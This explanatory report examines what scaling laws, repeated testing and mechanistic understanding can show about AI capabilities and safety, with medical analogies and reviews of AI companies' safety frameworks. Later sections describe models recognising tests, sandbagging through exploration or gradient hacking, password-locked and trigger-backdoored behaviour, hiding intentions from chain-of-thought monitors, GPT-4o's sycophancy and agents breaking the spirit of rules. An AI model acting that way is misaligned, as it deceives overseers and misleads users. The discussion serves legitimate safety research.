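In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and the test gives credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95%, 77%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

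"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic becomes a gradual improvement when answers are scored by how many digits are wrong. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The paper also shows that a harsh enough scoring rule can make ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

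This is good evidence that many of the jumps do not reflect a sudden change inside the model. The consequences can still be sudden, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in use. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. A gradual measure helps a developer foresee a jump in that score only if somebody chose the right measure in advance.

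Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even under gradual scoring. So the scoring explains a large share of the original cases but not all, and a developer cannot assume that a model performing at chance will improve smoothly.

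Developers can come closer to predicting useful abilities by predicting a more specific loss. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits Hoffmann's formula separately to a model's loss on each benchmark's text. The resulting curves depend on how developers select the training data, but the ordinary formula ignores this selection because it counts every token equally. Two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens can therefore differ considerably in what they are good at.

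### Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score

Trends in overall ability raise a similar problem. Google DeepMind tracks its progress on an internal index of capabilities, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. One possible reason was that AI had begun to speed up the company's own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report for the model, concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited the high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

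That explains the score by what the company invested more in, and implies that a smaller investment would have given a lower score. It does not describe how the extra resources changed the model, or which abilities improved and why. The effect of organisational investment is also hard to test, because no scaling law has a term for it and a company cannot easily train the same model again with a smaller team.

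The explanation for a rising score still matters because it affects what the score is evidence of. The research group Epoch AI suggests checking whether capability scores accelerate as a way to detect AI that improves itself. A larger training budget could produce the same acceleration, so researchers first have to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods. Epoch AI does this statistically, and estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

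Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that by late November Google DeepMind was instead attributing Gemini's advances to AI that helps build its successors, and that AI agents controlled part of the computing resources for developing new versions. This and the earlier account could both be true if AI did more of the work after October, or if its help only made up for research getting harder. An explanation that lists inputs can't distinguish these possibilities.

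### What can a developer forecast before a large run?

A developer can forecast a large training run's final loss well if the run uses the same methods and the same kind of text as the small ones. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

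Forecasts are less reliable when developers change their methods. After OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A formula fitted to pretraining runs could not have predicted the difference because it had no term for reinforcement learning. The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, five months before those models came out, and describes the two events as only roughly coinciding.

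A developer can also forecast some abilities if a test for them already exists and small models get partial credit on it. Without such a test, the developer has no curve to extend, and an ability can appear without warning, as Claude Mythos Preview's unplanned security skills did at Anthropic. Pachocki has said that some training runs surprised OpenAI, which has more experience with scaling laws than almost any other developer. A forecast of a dangerous ability would also have to account for the effects of post-training, better prompts and better tools, none of which appear in Hoffmann's formula.

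## When is testing enough without a mechanism?

A developer cannot predict from a scaling law which dangerous abilities a new model will have, so it has to test the finished model. A model that passes every test could still fail many times, because people may use a popular model billions of times after the developer has tested it a few thousand times.

### What a perfect result proves

Suppose a model fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run n independent trials. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out comes from:

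(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model gets through 10,000 trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 3 times in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 3 failures in 10,000, a billion uses would bring 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the testers cannot rule out one close to 300,000. To get the limit down to one failure in a billion uses, they would need three billion trials without a failure.

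Drug companies use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators also recommend it for side effects first reported after a drug goes on sale, and advise against estimating their frequency from the number of reports. The rule can exaggerate the risk of these effects, since a small trial gives a high limit even for a very rare effect.

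When a trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. The same questions apply to AI. If testers notice only half of a model's failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. The tests also have to be independent. Asking 100 questions 100 times each produces 10,000 answers, but little evidence about any other question.

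Repeating a question can still reveal failures that a single try would miss. A request with a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer will nearly always look safe when a tester tries it once, but if 10,000 people try it, at least one will almost certainly get a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast how risky the worst requests would be in a much larger collection.

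The method uses the pattern among the riskiest requests in a test to estimate the risk of rarer ones. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks in size by a third when the requests become ten times rarer. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the next two exponents are −2.67 and −1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then have about a 1 in 60 chance of getting a harmful answer, although no request in the test was nearly that risky.

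Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on four Anthropic models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the sampled requests, was too low 72% of the time. Like a scaling law, the forecast is a fitted curve. It assumes that users' requests will resemble the test requests, and it uses only the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so an unlucky sample can distort it.

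### Right once and right every time

Models can also fail at easy tasks they usually get right. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each try will get it right at least once in four tries 99.8% of the time, but all four times only 41% of the time. Standard benchmarks usually report the average for a single try, or count a question as correct if any of several tries succeeds.

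*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures consistency with 544 questions that people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

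Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures are failure rates around known weak spots, not for easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than on text.

*EarthRecord* (2026) reports a similar contrast for AI agents that use satellite images to answer questions about how land has changed. Each model answered 226 questions three times:

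| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 183 | 28 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

GPT-6 Luna, given each question three times, answered correctly in 40% of all attempts but got all three right on only 19% of the questions. Stronger models were much more consistent, but even small error rates add up in long jobs. A developer can discover all this by repeating its tests, without knowing why the model is inconsistent.

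### A plausible mechanism that misled doctors

One case from medicine is a warning against trusting an explanation more than a test. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that soon kills, and large studies had linked a quarter to a half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular heartbeats. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would save lives.

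The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that belief. It randomly assigned patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

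| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The trial included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs therefore had the effect the theory required, but the patients died more often, mostly from the kind of event their doctors were trying to prevent. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths.

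The theory was that the drugs suppress extra beats and that suppressing extra beats prevents deaths. Before CAST, drug companies had tested only the first claim. The theory was therefore not a tested account of the mechanism, and it wrongly predicted that giving patients the drugs would prevent deaths.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes a dispute among philosophers about the lesson of CAST. Jeremy Howick uses the trial to argue that doctors should trust randomised trials over mechanistic reasoning when the body's workings are complex and poorly understood. Bennett Holman replies that experts never agreed on the theory. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the link between extra beats and sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment.

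In Holman's account, drug companies created the appearance of agreement. They supported the cardiologist Joel Morganroth, who led the expert panel on how to judge the drugs and steered it away from criticism of the theory. The panel decided that approval trials could measure extra heartbeats instead of deaths, and the US drug regulator accepted this. The companies then promoted the drugs through repeated publications and seminars for doctors. Leefmann assumes this history is correct without checking it independently.

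Holman's reply weakens CAST as evidence against mechanistic reasoning, but not the case for running the trial, since only counting deaths revealed the harm. CAST also shows that empirical validation can fail, because the drugs had passed their approval tests. Those tests measured something easier to track than survival, which doctors hoped would predict it. AI developers take the same risk when they use a benchmark score to predict how useful or safe a model will be.

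### A cure that the Royal Navy lost

The Royal Navy had a cure for scurvy that worked and lost it because nobody knew which ingredient mattered. The surgeon John Woodall recommended lemon juice in 1617. In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind compared several treatments and found that oranges and lemons worked best. The James Lind Library describes his trial as "controlled empiricism", because he gave no theoretical reason for the treatments he chose. Without a theory, he had little to guide him beyond the trial, and he later recommended vegetables that were unlikely to work.

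Lloyd (1963), in *The Conquest of Scurvy*, notes that even when there was a cure, nobody knew what caused the disease, only that it went with a diet of salted food. Academic physicians preferred theories about bodily humours or sea air to an answer as simple as a lemon. After the Navy adopted lemon juice, scurvy admissions at its Haslar hospital fell from 1,457 in 1780 to only two in the years from 1806 to 1810.

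In 1860 the Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. According to Maciej Cegłowski's blog Idle Words (2010), the main motive was to buy from British plantations, and people at the time used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for any citrus fruit. BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* adds that people thought acid cured scurvy and that limes were more acidic. But the cure is vitamin C, and limes contain much less of it than lemons. The Navy's lime juice had often also lost some of its vitamin C through contact with air or copper pipes.

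People took a long time to notice that the juice was weak, because steamships had shortened voyages, so few sailors went months without fresh food and the juice was rarely needed to prevent scurvy. *The Lime-Juice Ration*, a medical article from 1900, called it "an article of medical faith" that remedies such as the daily dose of lime juice had practically wiped out scurvy. By 1911 a naval doctor on Robert Scott's Antarctic expedition favoured the theory that bacteria caused the disease by poisoning the blood with acid.

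With a mechanistic account, the Navy would have known that vitamin C mattered and acidity did not. A new trial of limes against lemons would also have exposed the mistake, but the Navy had no reason to run one because it thought the juices were interchangeable. People can use an explanation to work out which changes are safe. Without one, they have to repeat the test after every change that might matter, even if it seems trivial. AI developers face the same problem when they move a prompt to a new model.

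People made a similar mistake in both cases, although the cases seem to point in opposite directions. Doctors trusted an untested theory about extra heartbeats, and the Navy's suppliers trusted one about acid. A direct comparison of patients' outcomes would have settled the matter in each case.

### Is evidence of both kinds necessary?

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause normally takes both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that a mechanism connects them. Each makes up for a weakness in the other, because a correlation can come from a hidden common cause, and a real mechanism can be too weak to matter or something else can cancel it out. The heart drugs in CAST would have failed this requirement, because nobody had yet shown that they reduced deaths.

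Lind's case is a problem for the view, since he had good evidence that lemons worked long before anybody knew how. Defenders can answer that the view requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, which a well-run trial can itself provide. This answer saves the view but weakens it. Nobody doubts that some mechanism connects gated layers to lower loss, so Shazeer would have met the requirement in 2020 without explaining anything. The weakened view therefore gives little support to a mechanism-first norm, which requires a developer to know what the mechanism is.

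In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London defends putting accuracy before explanation. He points out that doctors have long relied on treatments they cannot explain, and that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. If an opaque system diagnoses patients more accurately than one that doctors can follow, choosing the one they can follow means more wrong diagnoses. But London says regulators should allow each system to be used only for tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

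That limit suits a program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan. It is much harder to apply to a language model that people use for thousands of tasks, because nobody can validate the model on all of them. London's argument for release without a mechanistic account is therefore stronger for a narrow medical system than for a general-purpose chatbot.

Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that nobody knows how to judge when tests are numerous and varied enough. A network might recognise pneumonia from a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays, and pass every test that uses that hospital's images. Such systems are called Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face. Images from other hospitals would expose this flaw, but only if testers thought to use them.

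Schuster and Boge also caution against relying too readily on explanations. Many methods for explaining a network's decisions are approximations, and there is usually no known correct answer to check them against. Schuster and Boge want different methods to agree, but acknowledge that they could all agree and still be wrong. A rule that accepted an unreliable explanation could repeat the mistake that led to CAST.

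A developer needs neither kind of reassurance if it can check each output before anyone relies on it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, accept a black box that speeds up an existing simulation if it accurately reproduces the simulation's results. They want more understanding from a system that claims a scientific discovery. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof can be checked directly. Kelly and colleagues mention Levent Alpöge's 2026 formalisation in the language Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, so a proof that passes is correct no matter how the AI that helped to find it works.

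### When can a developer rely on tests?

Most outputs do not come with such a check, so the developer has to rely on how the system did in earlier tests. That is reasonable only if people use the system much as the developer tested it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for applying CAST's result to heart conditions that the trial did not cover. The trial enrolled only people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Since nobody knew why the drugs killed, doctors could not work out who else was at risk. Training with random rewards greatly improved a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 but did little for its score on a competition newer than its training data, so a developer who had tested only on MATH-500 would have greatly overestimated the improvement on new problems.

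The developer must also be able to measure the harm, and the harm must appear soon enough for the tests to catch it. If a training method makes loss worse, the developer can usually see this within days. Flattery is harder to catch, and OpenAI had no specific release test for it when updating GPT-4o in April 2025. Almost no test before release would catch an effect that takes years to appear. For example, a two-week A/B test might show that people enjoy talking to a chatbot, but not whether they will have fewer friends five years later.

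How many trials are enough depends on how often people will use the system and how bad a failure would be. If a developer can accept ten failures per million uses, 300,000 trials without a failure are enough. That failure rate might be acceptable for badly formatted tables, but it would be far too high for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon, where one failure could be a catastrophe.

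Testing is also more likely to be enough when the developer can undo the damage. A company that runs a model on its own computers can go back to the previous version if users report a problem. If it publishes the weights, other people can change their copies, and the company cannot recall them. Withdrawing a model does not always reverse its effects, for example if an AI agent has deleted someone's only copy of a file.

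Finally, the system must not behave differently because someone is testing it. One of the models that learned to write insecure code gave malicious answers only when the prompt contained a trigger, so it would have passed any test that left the trigger out. The researchers had planted that trigger, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use without one.

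Training methods such as SwiGLU and Muon meet these conditions well. Developers test them on the same kind of work they will later be used for, the tests quickly give a numerical result, and the worst outcome is usually a wasted training run. This helps explain why adopting them without knowing how they work has done little visible harm. The finished model has to be judged separately, because a harmless optimiser can still help produce a model with dangerous abilities.

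### Testing abilities and testing intentions

A model might try to pass its tests, so the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) distinguishes two kinds of test in *When can we trust model evaluations?* A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself onto other computers, while an alignment evaluation measures when it would try. Hubinger thinks tests of behaviour can work well for capabilities but not for alignment.

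In the simplest test, testers give the model a task and record what it does. A model that recognises the test can choose whichever answer makes it look safe. Hubinger expects advanced models to be better at spotting tests than testers are at disguising them, because some things are easier to check than to fake. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers could not find them to use in a test.

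For capabilities, testers have a remedy, which is to train the model on the task before testing it. If the model is failing on purpose, the training should reward success and remove the habit. Hubinger compares the assumptions behind each approach:

| Test | What testers have to assume | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the task directly | The model is not trying to fool them | Abilities and intentions |
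| Train it on the task by reinforcement learning first | The model does not avoid every action that would earn a reward | Mainly abilities |
| Train it on worked examples first | The model cannot manipulate its own training | Mainly abilities |

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model does. If a model never seriously attempts a task, it never succeeds, and training has no success to reinforce, just as GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. Testers can counter it by first training the model on human examples, but they often choose reinforcement learning because people cannot produce good examples.

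Training on worked examples avoids that problem because the testers supply the successful attempts. To resist this training, a model would have to arrange its own thinking so that the updates didn't change it, which Hubinger calls gradient hacking. The model would need detailed knowledge of how each update affects the network. Hubinger expects this kind of test to stay reliable until models are well beyond human ability, unless developers let a model edit its own weights or store commitments in a database.

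His view of capabilities has support from a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues. They trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. But the researchers had trained these models to hide the ability, and a model that resisted on its own initiative might be harder to test.

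The remedy does not work for alignment, because the training changes what the testers want to measure. Suppose they train a model to accept being shut down, and it then accepts shutdown in every test. They know that it can behave that way, but not what it would have done before the training or what it will do when it thinks nobody is watching. Hubinger concluded that alignment tests would eventually have to measure how well developers understand a model, although he admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

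How much this matters depends on how likely a model is to deceive its testers. Hubinger considers such deception quite likely in advanced systems, and somebody who disagrees can put more trust in ordinary tests. In 2023 he thought capability tests were mostly enough for the time being, since few models could cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That is less reassuring now that models such as Claude Mythos Preview have advanced hacking skills.

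### Where trial and error fails

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues that if this process works for advanced AI, people will probably survive it, so safety researchers should concentrate on the ways this process could fail. A sudden jump in ability could leave no time for a second try, and a deceptive model could hide the problem. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures are more likely.

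People can train a system to hide its faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon stop their software from reporting errors, and customers are no better off. He thinks RLHF works in the same way, because the people who rate answers can penalise only the mistakes they notice. RLHF can also fix real problems. InstructGPT, which was trained with it, made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on some tasks. Wentworth accepts that such improvements will happen, but expects the remaining faults to be harder to see.

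Testing can also fail because the testers don't know what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, confirms that it works and publishes the plans. The design also makes it easy to build a bomb, but nobody thought to ask about that. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Testing an engine in a laboratory could not reveal the harm to people, which became clear only after decades of widespread use.

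Wentworth also borrows an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano about goals that are hard to measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because Bob's vote shows whether the persuasion worked, but trial and error will not teach the campaigner how to help Bob decide whether he should. A chatbot trained on users' approval could likewise become more persuasive without becoming more helpful.

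*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, accepts that these problems are serious but doubts that they are always fatal. It considers whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step. Behaviour provides some evidence about motives. For example, if a beaver builds a dam over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, an observer learns something about what the beaver wants. The obvious objection is that an advanced AI, unlike a beaver, might know it is in an experiment.

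The reply gives rough probabilities of disaster from three sources: 25% from sudden jumps in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what people should be aiming for. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is:

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

These numbers are guesses, as the reply acknowledges. Both sides think the step-by-step approach would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know that in advance. Wentworth answered that people who use something easy to measure as evidence about something hard to measure usually misunderstand how the two are related. In his view, the fields that make progress have ways around this, such as customers who can recognise a bad product.

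CAST gives some support to both sides. Doctors did misunderstand how extra heartbeats were related to survival, as Wentworth would expect. But researchers found the mistake within a couple of years of starting the trial, because deaths are easy to count. Testing is hardest when nobody can directly measure what matters, such as whether a model has good intentions.

A mechanistic account helps only if it covers the harm in question. Engineers could have understood how lead made engines run smoothly without learning anything about its effect on children's brains. They needed toxicology for that, and doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Similarly, a complete explanation of why Muon speeds up training would not show whether a model trained with it will deceive its users.

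## How have AI companies handled gains they could not explain?

AI companies usually release a model when they judge, based on its test results and their safeguards, that the risk is acceptable, even if nobody can explain why it is better than the last one. The largest developers have written this practice into safety frameworks, company policies for handling the most severe risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

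### What the safety frameworks require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels", the lowest levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could help cause severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research. The April 2026 version added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear earlier.

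Before releasing a new frontier model, Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time to measure what determined users could get out of it. The company sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to leave a safety margin.

Google DeepMind considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the levels. If it reaches one, the company must judge that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable and that the weights are secure enough against theft. For a critical level, it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. None of these conditions concerns how the model gained its abilities.

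After further post-training, Google DeepMind checks whether the model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. If the change could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk, it assesses the model again, whatever the cause, known or unknown.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on written argument. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that sets out the threats it considered, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The report does not have to explain why a model improved. Anthropic plans to use interpretability in its alignment assessments, but the purpose there is to check a model for dangerous tendencies.

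The policy makes the cause of a gain matter in one case, which is AI that automates AI research. Anthropic treats a model as having reached this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A dramatic acceleration of AI progress can also count, if it meets two main conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, normal progress is a factor of 9, and twice that progress is a factor of 81:

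3 × 3 = 9

9 × 9 = 81

It must also be plausible that much of the acceleration came from automated research rather than more staff or computing power. Anthropic therefore has to ask why progress sped up, although, as with Gemini 4 Argon, it would identify only the inputs. Plausibility is a low bar, so a company that couldn't separate the causes would have to be more cautious and lean towards treating the condition as met.

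The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has "High" and "Critical" levels of ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, explains that a High level in biology or chemistry triggers security controls and, for public release, safeguards against misuse. A High level in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a model at the Critical level.

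This leaves much to the companies' own judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and the outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's limited external accountability.

Anthropic has also loosened its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic promised in the policy's first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as long as it has a clear lead.

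Anthropic's argument would apply at least as strongly to a norm of understanding why a gain works before deploying it. Safeguards take months to build, whereas researchers have studied batch normalisation for more than ten years without agreeing on why it works. A company that adopted such a norm alone would soon fall behind.

### Pachocki's case for testing

In his September 2026 essay, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the clearest defence of relying on tests. He describes AI as "grown more than designed", and compares studying its inner workings to neuroscience, which finds small mechanisms but cannot fully describe the whole. Because there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation (how a model applies its training to new situations), he considers OpenAI's ability to validate its alignment techniques "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves".

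Pachocki's claim is about alignment (whether a model tries to do the right thing), not about capability gains in general. He wants more validation because the theory is missing, and he does not say that good tests make a theory unnecessary.

He gives two examples of why developers can't deduce the outcome from the technique. They can reward a model for behaving well during reinforcement learning, which is very effective on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned. Developers can instead build on the well-behaved characters a model learned from its pretraining text. If they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it may learn to adapt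 its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

OpenAI validates its models mainly by monitoring their chain of thought. It rewards the outcome of a model's reasoning and avoids judging the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly to avoid creating that incentive.

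Monitoring a model by reading the steps it writes depends on a partial account of the mechanism. The reader is watching part of the actual work if much of the model's ability comes from those steps, but sees less if the model can do the same work without writing it down. Developers who rely on testing can therefore still need to know something about how a model works to know what their tests measure.

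### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025 after tests looked good, but nobody had measured the update's harm. The company often tests small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data.

OpenAI found that the combined model generally did well on its standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag flattery in their hands-on testing. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

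OpenAI gave the measurements more weight than the testers' unease. It started releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the affair, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

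OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, the honest answer wins. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins:

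honest: (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70

flattering: (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75

OpenAI's A/B test could not correct the bias toward flattery that came from training, because the test also measured what users liked. A more flattering model could do better on it for the same reason it did better in training. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and a short test captures only that kind of feedback.

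OpenAI said only that the changes "may have played a part" in the model's flattery. The company could have tested this explanation by removing the changes and measuring the effect on flattery, but its release process had no such measure. With one in place, OpenAI could have caught the flattery before release, even without knowing its cause.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery and decided that behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release even when A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. The testers had noticed something the measurements missed, though they could not explain or quantify their unease. The company did not promise to explain future gains before deploying them.

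### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that tests had shown was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. It restricted access to the model instead of releasing it to everyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei later described this as holding Mythos back for four months for safety.

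General improvement could have produced such a skill without any new kind of reasoning. Like a long maths problem, an attack takes many steps in a row, so a model that only becomes more reliable at each step can seem to have gained a new ability.

A rival explanation is that the training was closer to hacking than the word "explicitly" suggests. Developers train models on large numbers of programming tasks, many of which involve finding faults in code, and a program can check whether the model succeeded. A model could get a lot of practice at security work this way without anyone intending to teach it. A developer could distinguish between the explanations by training a similar model without those tasks and comparing the two. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity for Astra, an OpenAI model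 that reached a similar point that summer, but this is consistent with either explanation.

If particular training tasks produced the skill, a developer could leave them out when training its next model. If the skill comes with being good at programming, removing it would probably make the model less useful, and other companies should expect it to appear in their own models. But Anthropic could decide on the restriction without knowing which explanation was right, because it had measured a dangerous ability and the danger was the same either way.

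### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes the company's response to this and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. It planned to get that evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations, so it required better empirical validation rather than a mechanistic account.

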